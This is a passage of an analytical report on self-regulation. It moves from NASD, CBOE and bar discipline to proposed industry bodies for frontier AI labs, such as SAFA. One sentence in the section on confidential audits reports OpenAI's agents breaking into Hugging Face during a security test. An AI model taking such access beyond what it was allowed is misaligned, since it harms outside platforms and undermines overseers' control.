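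Nasdaq dealers quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar, so one of them could have bid $20.625 and halved that cost. But by convention, if dealers' own spreads in a stock were 75 cents or more, they were all expected to quote it only in quarters, so the best available spread could never fall below 25 cents. Before May 1994, dealers quoted about 78 per cent of domestic Nasdaq stocks priced above $10 this way.

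The SEC had good evidence that dealers were not avoiding odd eighths in their public quotes just because they liked round numbers. Many of the same dealers also traded on Instinet, a private system whose prices the general public did not see. There they quoted the same stocks in odd and even eighths about equally often, and about 85 per cent of their quotes were better than the best public price. A better quote on Instinet did not oblige dealers to give the public a better price, so they had less reason to stop each other from offering one.

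Some dealers enforced the pricing convention on Nasdaq with harassing telephone calls and refusals to trade. One trader said he gave in to the calls when he was a junior because "I wanted to be accepted". The Justice Department found no evidence that all the market makers had expressly agreed to the convention. The SEC's findings were consistent with that, but it still concluded that the convention harmed investors.

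The NASD had known about all this for years. In June 1990 members of its Trading Committee discussed the convention. One called it an "ethic", and two others said anyone who narrowed the spreads would get calls. NASD lawyers and surveillance staff were in the room. The committee left the matter to a traders' trade association. Two years later a senior NASD executive described the quoting pattern and the peer pressure in a memo to top management, and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. The NASD still did not investigate. When the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published evidence of the pattern in 1994, the NASD publicly denied the problem and sponsored research to discredit them.

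The NASD was motivated by competition as well as loyalty to the dealers. The New York Stock Exchange was using Nasdaq's wide spreads to lure companies away, and the SEC thought the NASD had treated the spreads as a commercial problem when it should have treated them as a possible violation.

### How market makers gained influence

Market makers' seats on the board and on the district committees gave them a say in whom the NASD charged. The district committees also admitted new members, approved settlements and judged contested cases, so the same people could decide whom to prosecute and who was guilty. Market makers also dominated the Trading Committee, which drafted rules for their own market. Some NASD committee members sat on the board or a committee of a trade association at the same time.

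They used this influence against brokerages that traded heavily through the Small Order Execution System (SOES), which automatically filled customers' small orders at the prices market makers displayed. Many market makers hated SOES, and the Trading Committee and the dealers' trade associations proposed rules to limit its use. In New York, a committee of mostly people from market-making firms delayed applications from brokerages that seemed likely to trade on SOES, and encouraged restrictions that the NASD's rules did not authorise.

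NASD managers had also begun to speak of "customer service", with member firms as the customers, and asked firms to rate individual examiners. In 1992 a senior executive congratulated staff on a disciplinary case, calling it the best service they could have given individual investors and "our market maker customers". An examiner whose career depends on ratings from the firms she examines has a reason to be lenient, even if no firm ever offers her a job.

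### What the SEC found about enforcement

The NASD pursued SOES firms energetically. It listed a telephone number for reporting SOES violations, used tips from market makers to identify suspects, and sent examiners on special sweeps.

The NASD was much more lenient with market makers. They had to honour the prices they displayed, and refusing to do so was called "backing away". The NASD acted on such refusals only if the victim filed a written complaint, which could take months to resolve. A guilty dealer got a letter of caution or a fairly small fine, and the victim never got the trade. In 1994 SOES firms filed several thousand such complaints. An NASD committee dismissed most of them, using criteria that contradicted both the SEC's rule and the NASD's own. When it did find violations, it sometimes grouped them together and imposed lighter sanctions than the NASD's guidelines recommended.

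Dealers also had to report each trade within 90 seconds. They reported at least 3.6 per cent of Nasdaq trades late between February and December 1994, about 40 times the rate on the New York Stock Exchange. Large trades were late more often than small ones, which is suspicious because news of a large trade is more likely to move the price against the dealer. The NASD brought very few cases over late reports, and its penalties were often lighter than the guidelines recommended.

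The SEC's only figures on firm size count formal cases against members of both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the larger firms:

| Year | Backing away | Late or faulty trade reports | Excess spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 1992 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| 1993 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| 1994 | 2 | 3 | 65 |
| 1995 | 13 | 16 | 44 |

Two cases in 1994 is very few compared with several thousand complaints, although three firms filed most of those complaints and some of the dealers they accused may have been small. The last column shows that the NASD could bring cases against larger firms when it wanted to. But the rule in that column did little to help customers. It limited each dealer's spread to 125 per cent of the average of the three narrowest. If three dealers cut their spreads from 75 to 50 cents, the limit for everyone else would fall from about 94 to about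 63 cents. This gave dealers another reason to stop their rivals from narrowing spreads, and the SEC made the NASD repeal or rewrite the rule.

The SEC established that the NASD went easier on market makers than on the firms that traded against them, but it did not measure a gap between large and small firms. As with Tuch's investment bankers, a firm's line of business seems to have mattered more than its size. The SEC published no comparable figures for small firms, made no findings about individual market makers, and took no position on whether the NASD's cases against SOES firms had merit. The NASD said it believed those firms were causing serious problems. Some late reports were due to poor computer systems, and the NASD's own surveillance was outdated. The evidence is still stronger than a comparison of fines, because the investigators could read the memos, see which complaints the committee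 had rejected and check its reasons against the rules.

### The 1996 reforms

Karmel observes that Congress and the SEC have frequently used scandals to impose new governance on self-regulators that behaved like "private clubs". The NASD's settlement followed that pattern. Besides the changes to its board and hearings described earlier, it agreed to:

- take the power to authorise charges away from the district and market surveillance committees;
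- protect its staff's independence in disciplinary and regulatory matters;
- apply the same published criteria to every applicant for membership;
- set up an internal audit staff that reports to the board;
- deal with backing-away complaints during the trading day, so that the customer can still get the trade;
- record every order from receipt to execution, so that staff can reconstruct what happened;
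- forbid dealers explicitly from coordinating prices or retaliating against competitors.

The NASD also moved regulation into a separate subsidiary, NASD Regulation, whose board had equal numbers of industry and non-industry directors. It authorised $25 million for better surveillance and more staff, and committed another $75 million over five years. Industry members kept a majority on each hearing panel.

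A researcher could apply the before-and-after test described earlier to the NASD's transfer of charging decisions from committees to staff, comparing large firms with small ones. The result would be hard to interpret because the NASD was also hiring staff and buying better surveillance at the time.

The SEC's attention had an effect even before the reforms. Cases against the larger firms for backing away rose from an average of 1.5 a year to 13 in 1995, and cases over trade reports from 5.5 to 16. In 1995 the committees still controlled charging, and market-making firms still had the same influence on the board. The SEC attributes the change to the NASD learning of the SEC's concerns. This fits the prediction that a self-regulator enforces its rules more strictly when the government is watching, but it is little evidence of how long the effect lasts.

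### The Chicago Board Options Exchange

In June 2013 the Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE) agreed to pay $6 million, the first financial penalty that the SEC (2013) had imposed on an exchange for failing in its duties as a regulator. The case concerned short selling, in which a trader sells shares that he doesn't own. His brokerage generally had three days to deliver the shares. If it failed, it had to buy or borrow them by the start of trading the next day. CBOE moved enforcement of this rule to a different department in 2008, and after that neither its surveillance nor the complaints it received led to action against any firm. Its investigators had no formal training on the rule, and CBOE never made sure that they had read it.

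In February 2009 CBOE received a complaint about a customer's account at optionsXpress, a member that The Japan Times' *SEC fines Chicago exchange for regulatory lapses* (2013) identifies as a unit of the brokerage Charles Schwab. CBOE's investigators did not know how to tell whether a delivery had failed, and they closed the case later that year. In December the SEC began its own investigation, and CBOE failed to hand over information it requested. CBOE staff also edited and supplied information for optionsXpress's Wells submission, the document in which a firm argues against proposed charges. Some of what they contributed was inaccurate and misleading. According to the SEC's order, which calls the conduct "egregious", CBOE did not disclose this help when the SEC's staff asked about the underlying matter.

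Four days before CBOE's settlement, an administrative law judge found that optionsXpress had helped to carry out sham transactions. CBOE had therefore helped to defend conduct that it should have been policing.

Incompetence explains CBOE's failure to enforce the rule better than favouritism does. Staff who don't understand a rule will miss violations at firms of every size, and CBOE took no action against anyone. But lack of training doesn't explain why CBOE helped edit optionsXpress's Wells submission, the firm's defence to the SEC. The SEC concluded that CBOE had put the firm's interests ahead of its regulatory duties. It also found that CBOE had made unauthorised payments to some members and not others, which it called unfair discrimination. It did not report how much of CBOE's business optionsXpress supplied, or whether CBOE would have given a tiny member the same help. The case shows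 that CBOE protected a member, but one case can't establish that a self-regulator protects large members more than small ones.

The SEC had already censured CBOE in 1989 for failing to enforce some of its rules despite compelling circumstantial evidence, and ordered it to deal with potential conflicts of interest. The Philadelphia and Boston exchanges were also censured for failures in 1980. The government chose to bring all these cases, so they don't show how often exchanges enforce their rules properly. They suggest, though, that a censure may not prevent similar failures at the same exchange twenty years later. After the 2013 case, the SEC took into account CBOE's new chief compliance officer, bigger regulatory budget, compulsory training and review of its regulatory department's independence, and decided not to restrict its operations.

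### Lawyers in California

The gap that Kedia and colleagues found between large and small audit firms was in the SEC's charges, not in the accounting profession's own discipline. Lawyers are a more useful case, because bar associations discipline thousands of people who work at firms of every size.

The State Bar of California licenses the state's lawyers and gets most of its money from their fees. Around 2001 it spent more than two-thirds of its budget on discipline. Full-time judges, who are not practising lawyers, hear the cases. By late 2020 its board had seven lawyers and six members of the public, all appointed by the state's supreme court, governor or legislature. Large law firms therefore have fewer formal means of influence than market makers had at the NASD. The State Bar of California's *2017 Annual Attorney Discipline Report* (2018) explains that the bar's specialist membership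 groups moved to a separate non-profit body in 2018.

California's legislature ordered a study of whether the bar treated solo and small-firm lawyers differently. The law (LegalFix, *Section 6095.1*) defined a small firm as one with ten lawyers or fewer and required figures on prosecutions and their outcomes for solo practitioners, small firms and large firms. According to the Daily Journal's *State Bar Issues Discipline Report* (2001), solo and small-firm lawyers made up nearly 95 per cent of those the bar investigated and more than 97 per cent of those it prosecuted. Solo practitioners alone accounted for about 78 per cent of completed prosecutions.

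The two larger percentages imply a noticeable difference between the groups, even though they look almost the same. The bottom three rows of this table apply them to a hypothetical year in which the bar investigates 1,000 lawyers and prosecutes 100.

| | Solo and small-firm lawyers | All other lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those investigated | Nearly 95% | Just over 5% |
| Share of those prosecuted | More than 97% | Less than 3% |
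| Investigated | 950 | 50 |
| Prosecuted | 97 | 3 |
| Chance of prosecution once investigated | 10% | 6% |

So once the bar had opened an investigation, a solo or small-firm lawyer was at least 1.7 times as likely to be prosecuted. This ratio is more informative than the raw shares because it doesn't depend on how many lawyers work at each kind of firm or how many clients complain. But it doesn't account for what the lawyers had done. Theft of a client's money is easier to prosecute than a conflict of interest in a merger. The law also required the bar to leave agreements in lieu of discipline out of its count of prosecutions. If lawyers at large firms were better at negotiating these agreements, that could explain some of the difference, just as private warnings could at FINRA.

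The gap in prosecutions per lawyer was much larger, though its exact size is uncertain. Blawg401's *Rule 5.1 and the Solo Lawyer* cites a 2017 survey in which 20.8 per cent of California's lawyers practised alone, but few lawyers responded and the survey came sixteen years after the study. Solo practitioners faced 78 per cent of prosecutions in 2001, so even if they had made up 40 per cent of the profession, each would have been about five times as likely to be prosecuted as another lawyer.

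A former State Bar prosecutor, writing for the California Lawyers Association, recalls that over 95 per cent of the discipline cases they were assigned in almost ten years were against solo or small-firm lawyers. That matches the 2001 figures, but it can't show whether the bar was unfair.

### Complaints, controls and counsel

The bar returned to the question in 2019, with much better data. George Farkas, an education professor, had studied racial disparities in probation and disbarment through 2018 among 116,363 lawyers, 95 per cent of those admitted between 1990 and 2009. The bar's staff then extended his analysis to solo practitioners.

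The State Bar of California's *Racial Disparities in Attorney Discipline Fact Sheet* reports that solo practitioners were more likely than lawyers at larger firms to face discipline. When staff controlled for factors such as the number of complaints and how often the lawyer had legal representation, the gap shrank substantially and remained statistically significant only for probation. Among the self-regulators covered here, this is the best evidence that something other than favoritism explains most of the gap, because the data cover nearly everyone admitted to the bar over two decades, including people who were never disciplined.

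But some of those controls may hide unfairness. Complaints come from outside the bar, but the bar decides which ones to investigate. Suppose clients file 100 equally serious complaints against solo practitioners and 100 against large-firm lawyers. The bar investigates 60 of the first group and 30 of the second, then disciplines half of those it investigates, or 30 solo practitioners and 15 large-firm lawyers. A researcher who controls for the number of investigations will find no gap, even though the bar's decisions about whom to investigate caused the whole difference. Farkas's analysis of race controlled for investigations and previous discipline, so it is open to this objection. If the bar's analysis of solo practitioners used the same controls, the remaining gap for probation may understate the real difference.

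Complaints are also an imperfect measure of misconduct. Solo and small-firm lawyers receive more complaints than lawyers at large firms, according to the Daily Journal's *Black attorneys in California disciplined at higher rates, study finds* (2019). They may behave worse, or make more mistakes because nobody checks their work. But their clients are also more likely to be individuals with a divorce or an injury claim, for whom a complaint to the bar is the obvious remedy. A company unhappy with a large law firm can refuse to pay, hire another firm or sue.

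Legal representation is the control most relevant to the argument about resources. Like a broker at a tiny firm, a solo practitioner may have to answer the regulator's letters alone, and could do worse as a result even if the bar holds everyone to the same standard. The bar planned to study why representation made such a difference. A later paper for the State Bar of California's board listed twelve possible reforms from the law professor Christopher Robertson, including some on old closed complaints, legal representation and hiding lawyers' identities.

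The rules may also fit small practices better. The law professors Hazard and Schneyer point out that bar discipline developed when most lawyers worked alone or in small firms. The bar charges individual lawyers, and deciding whether one person broke a rule is harder at a large firm, where several people may share responsibility. FINRA, by contrast, can charge the firm itself.

### A gap without dominant firms

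Wyoming is a useful check because few of its lawyers work in anything like a large firm. About two-thirds of the state's active lawyers practise alone or with one other lawyer. In *Ethical Challenges for Small/Sole Practitioners*, Gifford (2020) reviewed every disciplinary order since 2011 for the state bar's discipline office, where he works. Solo practitioners received 70 per cent of the orders, lawyers in two-lawyer firms 10 per cent and government lawyers 11 per cent, which leaves about 9 per cent for lawyers in firms of three or more.

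Per lawyer, solo practitioners and those in pairs were therefore about twice as likely as everyone else to be disciplined. Unlike most of the evidence on FINRA, Gifford's count includes private reprimands. It doesn't include complaints that the bar dismissed, or control for the type of work. The comparison group consists of government lawyers and firms with as few as three lawyers, so it is hard to see which powerful members the Wyoming bar could have been protecting. Something about working alone probably explains much of the gap. A lawyer with no partner has nobody to notice a missed deadline or take over a case during an illness.

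Small brokerages have some of the same weaknesses as solo practitioners. If regulators discipline solo practitioners more heavily even where no large firm dominates the profession, then heavier discipline of small brokerages by FINRA would not by itself show that large firms had bought leniency with their fees.

Some lawyers still suspect favouritism. In *A New Year's Resolution Gone Bad And A Final Jeopardy Answer*, an Above the Law columnist calls it an "open secret" that California's discipline system goes after lawyers without name recognition or publicists, because their cases take less work and money. She blames the legislature for underfunding the system. She also discusses Thomas Girardi, a prominent Los Angeles trial lawyer who avoided discipline for decades. A lawyer can be influential without running a large firm, and a study that sorts lawyers only by firm size would count any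 leniency towards a famous lawyer at a small firm as leniency towards small firms.

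## Would an industry-funded AI body go easier on the dominant labs?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable AI models. Their planned standards body is the latest of several AI self-regulators that people in industry, government and law proposed in 2026. All of the proposals borrow from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. None of the proposed bodies has disciplined anyone yet, so the record of securities regulation is one of the few guides to how such a body would treat its most powerful members.

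### Five proposals

Mark Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require every frontier lab to join an SRO under a new government agency (*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). The SRO could fine a lab, suspend its model or, in extreme cases, bar it from operating. Thomas would build it out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group in which most of the big labs already coordinate on risk.

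Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) followed in June with a similar structure. Each lab would publish its own safety framework, and outside auditors would check once a year whether the lab had followed it. Google doesn't explain what would happen to a lab that failed an audit. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "voluntary".

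Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July. He suggests that labs first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the US. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wants independent members to hold a majority on the board.

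Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the story, published in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), AI companies and Wall Street firms would both have a larger role in setting safety standards. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator and what the SEC would do.

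By September the federal route had stalled, and the three labs went ahead with the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan reports that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李's Chinese summary of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the labs to agree on standards among themselves first.

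OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, and it does not appear to have launched by early December. That month, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that all three had signed the Dumfries House Principles, which are voluntary pledges and not a self-regulator.

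| Proposal | Funding | Members | Board | Powers | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Fees from labs | Compulsory for labs above a set size | One seat per lab, plus independent directors | Binding rules, fines, suspensions, bars | New federal agency |
| Google, June | Industry | Any company with a frontier model | Independent and industry directors | Standards and audits; no penalties described | A department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy |
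| Hassabis, July | Mostly industry | Any lab whose models reach a capability threshold | Mostly independent, with industry, government and open-source members | Voluntary tests that could become compulsory; could coordinate a slowdown | Federal government |
| Bessent plan, July | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported | Vetting models for safety | SEC |
| SAFA, September | Not reported, presumably the labs | Undecided beyond the three founders | Not reported | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors; no enforcement powers set out | None |

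### Differences from FINRA

The plan for SAFA lacks most of the features that limit large firms' influence at FINRA.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 3,200 | Three founders |
| Largest payer's share of the budget | About 1% | 33%, if the founders pay equally |
| Consequence of leaving | The firm must leave the brokerage business | Some loss of reputation |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Not reported |
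| Who brings charges | Staff, with approval from a separate office | Not set out |
| Outside check | The SEC can change rules and hear appeals | None |
| What outsiders can see | Settlements and decisions, but not private warnings | Not set out |

The other plans would put a government agency above the self-regulator, and some would eventually make its rules compulsory. Even so, Thomas expects a supervised self-regulator to have perhaps a dozen members.

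If SAFA starts with only its founders, it will have no small members to treat worse than large ones. It could still go easy on all three founders, or write standards that favor them over their competitors. In DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's model of self-regulation, the members are identical and the SRO enforces too little against all of them, so the model fits SAFA better than FINRA.

In that model, only the threat of government action makes the SRO stricter. According to 李, the White House was not actively pushing new AI rules in September, so the threat to SAFA was weak. It would be weaker still if officials could not see whether SAFA enforced its standards. In van Koten's experiments on that situation, most pairs ended up with a self-regulator that did nothing.

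### Three payers

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. If SAFA employed 60 of them and had no other costs, its three founders would each pay $20 million a year, splitting the bill equally. If one founder left, SAFA would have to either dismiss 20 engineers or ask the other two founders for $30 million each.

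| | Three equal payers | Twelve equal payers | FINRA, losing a firm with $30 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of budget lost | 33% | 8% | 1.2% |
| Increase in everyone else's fees to replace it | 50% | 9% | 1.2% |

An average FINRA member would account for about 0.03 per cent of FINRA's budget. A one-third share is closer to the 47 per cent of transaction charges that one member paid at the National Stock Exchange. SAFA would depend even more on its largest lab if fees followed revenue or computing power and that lab were much bigger than the others.

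A frontier lab might leave a voluntary body to escape a penalty, though not to save $20 million, and that limits how severe the body's penalties can be. Suppose the trust that SAFA membership brings from customers and officials is worth $300 million a year to each lab, while the tests and delays cost it $200 million. Each lab is then $100 million a year better off as a member. If SAFA fined a lab $150 million, the lab would do better to leave, at least if it looked only a year ahead. The fine therefore can't exceed $100 million, although releasing a model before its tests were finished might earn the lab several times as much.

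The other two labs would also want to keep the fine low. If the departing lab released its models faster and took $150 million of business from each of them, staying in SAFA would now cost each $50 million a year. They would leave too, and SAFA would collapse even though all three had been better off with it. Labs have already reacted to each other in this way. Thomas recounts that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

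These figures are invented, and membership could be worth more. Hassabis told Axios that being designated a frontier lab would carry prestige. If large customers or insurers required SAFA's approval, leaving would be expensive, and SAFA could be much stricter without driving labs out.

If membership were compulsory by law, labs could no longer threaten to leave, but they could still lobby. The reported opposition from Meta and Nvidia suggests that large technology companies can help block a regulator before it is created. This is better evidence of influence over who regulates the industry than over individual cases, which nobody can observe yet.

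### Few evaluators, and few employers

Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and the labs offer many of the jobs for those who do. According to 李, the candidates for SAFA's scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

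A body that refused anyone with ties to a lab would have fewer qualified people to choose from. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. His replacement resigned after about three months.

Evidence on the revolving door suggests that how lenient evaluators are would depend on who hired them next. An evaluator who hopes to work at the lab whose model she is testing is in the same position as the patent examiners who favoured their future employers. One who hopes to join an independent auditing firm may benefit from being strict, because demanding standards would create more work for auditors. The SEC lawyers who left for specialist law firms were in a similar position. SAFA plans to certify such auditors, so a large auditing profession might eventually make evaluators' careers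 less dependent on the labs.

Labs could also influence the tests by lending their staff. Thomas suggests that research and safety staff from the labs serve on the committees that write audit rules. Hassabis proposes developing the first tests in consultation with the labs, then having the body write its own and keep them secret so labs can't tailor their models to pass. Until then, a lab that helped write a test could prepare for it, as KPMG did for its inspections, which would give it an advantage over a startup with nobody on the committee.

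### Stopping a dominant model

FINRA expelled only one firm in 2025, and an AI body would probably be even more reluctant to ban a leading lab's model. Thousands of businesses may depend on the model. Billions of dollars and years of research could also be at stake, according to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Critics would also accuse the body of helping China. When the Chinese startup Moonshot released a strong model in July, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed America for "tying itself in knots" over AI approvals, according to Claims Journal.

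In June, however, US export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, and OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of its next model. Both companies called the government's actions excessive. The episode shows that a dominant model can be taken off the market briefly, but it isn't evidence that an industry body would be willing to do it, because the Commerce Department takes no fees from Anthropic and its orders have legal force.

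Delaying a model's release does not take away a service that customers already use. Concern for bystanders is therefore a weaker excuse for leniency in a pre-release test than in the expulsion of a big brokerage. But the lab loses sales to rivals every week it waits, so it will fight a delay as hard as a brokerage would fight expulsion.

SAFA might have a legal reason to avoid severe penalties. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust law may deter labs from cooperating even where cooperation is clearly beneficial. If SAFA's three founders jointly kept a fourth company's model off the market, that company could argue that its competitors had conspired against it. A penalized founder with good lawyers could make a similar argument against the other two founders. FINRA is less exposed to such claims because Congress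 set up the system under which it disciplines its members.

### Confidential audits of a lab's own rules

Under Google's plan, auditors would see a predefined set of documents, such as the technical summaries that labs publish with their models. The lab could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditors finished their report, which would go confidentially to the self-regulator. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a public report on a security flaw could help someone steal or misuse the model. But Google does not propose to publish even whether a lab passed, so outsiders would learn less about these audits than they do about FINRA's cases.

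The auditors would also begin by holding each lab to its own framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions. A lab that promises little can easily comply. For example, one lab might promise to delay any model that scores above 20 on a test of dangerous knowledge, while another promises only to "consider" the score. An auditor could fault the first for releasing a model that scored 21 but could hardly fault the second for releasing one that scored 60. Google intends common standards to replace this arrangement later.

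Many safety failures happen inside a lab, where customers and competitors can't see them. 李 mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the code platform Hugging Face during a security test. Hugging Face was able to notice the intrusion, but if a similar failure harmed nobody outside the lab, the self-regulator would have to rely on the lab to report it. SAFA plans to set rules for such reports, but the reports will reveal little if labs attract more scrutiny by reporting failures than by staying silent.

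### Twenty cases are too few

Even complete records might not reveal bias, because there would be so few cases. Suppose an AI self-regulator imposed sanctions in three of ten cases against dominant labs and seven of ten against smaller developers. That difference could be due to chance.

The gap between 30 and 70 per cent could easily be due to chance. There are 184,756 ways to distribute ten sanctions among twenty cases, and in 33,052 of them the two groups differ by at least this much in either direction. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this wide would therefore appear about 18 per cent of the time if the sanctions fell at random. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 per cent before they rule out chance.

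The test can also miss a real bias. If the self-regulator's true sanction rates for the two groups were 30 and 70 per cent, a researcher with ten cases from each group would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding it, she would need nearly 30 cases from each group, or more than 100 if the true rates were 40 and 60 per cent. An AI body that decided three cases a year in each group would take more than nine years to reach even 30, and its rules, its staff and the models would all have changed by then.

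The calculation also treats the cases as independent. If all ten cases against dominant labs concerned the same three companies, their outcomes might share a cause, such as one lab's unusually good safety team. A researcher could not then tell whether a lab such as Google was treated differently because it was dominant or for some other reason specific to that company.

So a finding of "no significant difference" would be almost no evidence that an AI body was fair. Investigators would learn more by reading the case files, as the SEC did at the NASD, and with only twenty cases they could read them all closely.

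### Rules that burden other developers

An AI body could also favour its founders through the rules it writes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Startups and open-source developers would find the process much harder.

Thomas replies that compliance costs are not a meaningful barrier at the frontier, where a model costs billions of dollars in computing power. A $20 million compliance bill would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $2 billion model but 20 per cent to the cost of a $100 million one, and cheaper models may soon reach the threshold. The Moonshot model that worried Sacks rivalled more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Thomas's argument therefore works only if the threshold keeps excluding developers who build good models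 cheaply, or if the tests cost them less.

Whoever sets the threshold also decides which companies pay for compliance and, in most of the plans, which have a say in the rules. The founders could benefit from a low threshold, which would impose costs on smaller competitors, or from a high one, which would spare those competitors the costs but exclude them while the founders wrote standards that might bind them later. Hassabis would let the body set the threshold itself, and SAFA plans to do the same. Google would let either the body or a government standards institute set it.

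李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be part of SAFA's first round of evaluations, although its standards could apply to them once their models were capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that this would make it hard for open-source developers to help set the standards. For now, though, developers outside SAFA would also avoid its tests, which could even hurt the founders if Meta released models faster as a result.

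Rules that look neutral could hurt open-weight developers most, because they let anyone download their models. Hassabis wants labs to help fix critical vulnerabilities after release. A lab can quickly change a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall downloaded copies. Such a rule might still be justified, since a dangerous open model may be harder to control. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities beyond any government's control, though he stressed that the major labs' own future models were risky too. But his company would benefit commercially from strict rules on open models whether or not he is right about the danger.

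Nasdaq is a close precedent, since its market makers helped draft rules that restricted the firms trading against them. The evidence for this kind of favouritism is stronger than the evidence that FINRA fines large firms less, and it doesn't depend on having thousands of members.

### Reasons for optimism

Thomas argues that members of an AI SRO would want it to scrutinise their rivals. Complying with a rule may cost one lab much less than another, so some lab will always gain from its enforcement. Engineers at one lab are also well placed to notice implausible test results published by a competitor.

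However, Nasdaq's dealers were competitors too, and they still protected their common interest in wide spreads. Labs may have a similar interest in lenient tests. With only three members, a lab that reports another can expect retaliation. If each lab knows of a violation by each of the others, all three may prefer to stay silent. Labs are most likely to report a rival that has gained business by breaking a rule the others follow, and least likely to report a violation that all three have committed.

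Another reason for optimism is that an AI body would have few members to inspect. Thomas points out that Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, could hide among thousands of brokerages. FINRA's 970 risk-based examinations in 2025 could have covered at most about 30 per cent of its members. An AI body with three members and 60 engineers could assign 20 engineers to each lab all year. It would need that many, because one lab may run more experiments in a week than an inspector could review in a year. But long assignments would bring the inspectors closer to the people they inspect.

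The labs are also famous, so journalists, governments and outside researchers watch them closely. Ignoring a public failure at OpenAI would embarrass a self-regulator far more than overlooking one at a ten-person brokerage would embarrass FINRA. Publicity should help most with publicly known accidents, and much less with a weak test result that only the lab and the evaluator have seen.

### Supporters and critics

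Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed Hassabis's plan, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful, according to Kahn. Sacks, who has generally opposed licensing AI models, preferred it to direct government regulation. Agreement among competitors suggests the plan is workable for them, but not that it would be strict, since most of them run companies it would regulate.

Supporters outside the labs mostly stress speed and expertise. Thomas argues that an SRO could pay engineers $1 million a year, which Congress is very unlikely to let a government agency do. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, an AI officer at a lobbying firm, thinks an SRO could update its tests faster than government can write rules, but warns that the risk of capture is especially serious when a regulator has only a handful of members.

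Critics disagree about what the problem is, and some object to self-regulation itself. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called Hassabis's plan "self-serving". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wants independent audits of whether labs meet the standards and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a model's release, although his company is now helping to plan a body with no government oversight.

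Kahn cites two other critics of FINRA's record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. His former role makes his opinion notable, but it comes without figures. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA did not apply its new "restricted" label for high-risk brokerages to any firm in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. This suggests that FINRA can be lenient in general, but not that it is easier on large firms.

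The Cato Institute has almost the opposite worry, that one private body would have too much power over who may compete. It expects the government to take over more and more of such a body's decisions, as happened to securities SROs, and prefers several specialised evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* raises the concern that Google is helping to define which AI problems count. Google would make the new body responsible for national-security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave everyday harms largely to existing law. A regulator could then enforce all its rules without addressing much of what people dislike about the labs.

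### What carries over from securities

The Nasdaq case applies best to an AI body because it concerned who wrote the rules and who decided which complaints to pursue. SAFA's founders will shape its standards, and nobody has yet said who will decide on violations. The SEC's milder treatment of big brokerages and audit firms suggests that a taxpayer-funded AI agency might also be lenient with labs that can afford long disputes or claim to be indispensable.

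FINRA's case counts by firm size are much less useful, because no frontier lab resembles a brokerage with ten employees. Customers win less often in arbitration against large brokerages, but this is also of little use here because none of the five proposals includes a forum for customers' claims. The discipline of solo lawyers might be relevant to lone open-source developers, but only if an AI body had authority over those developers.

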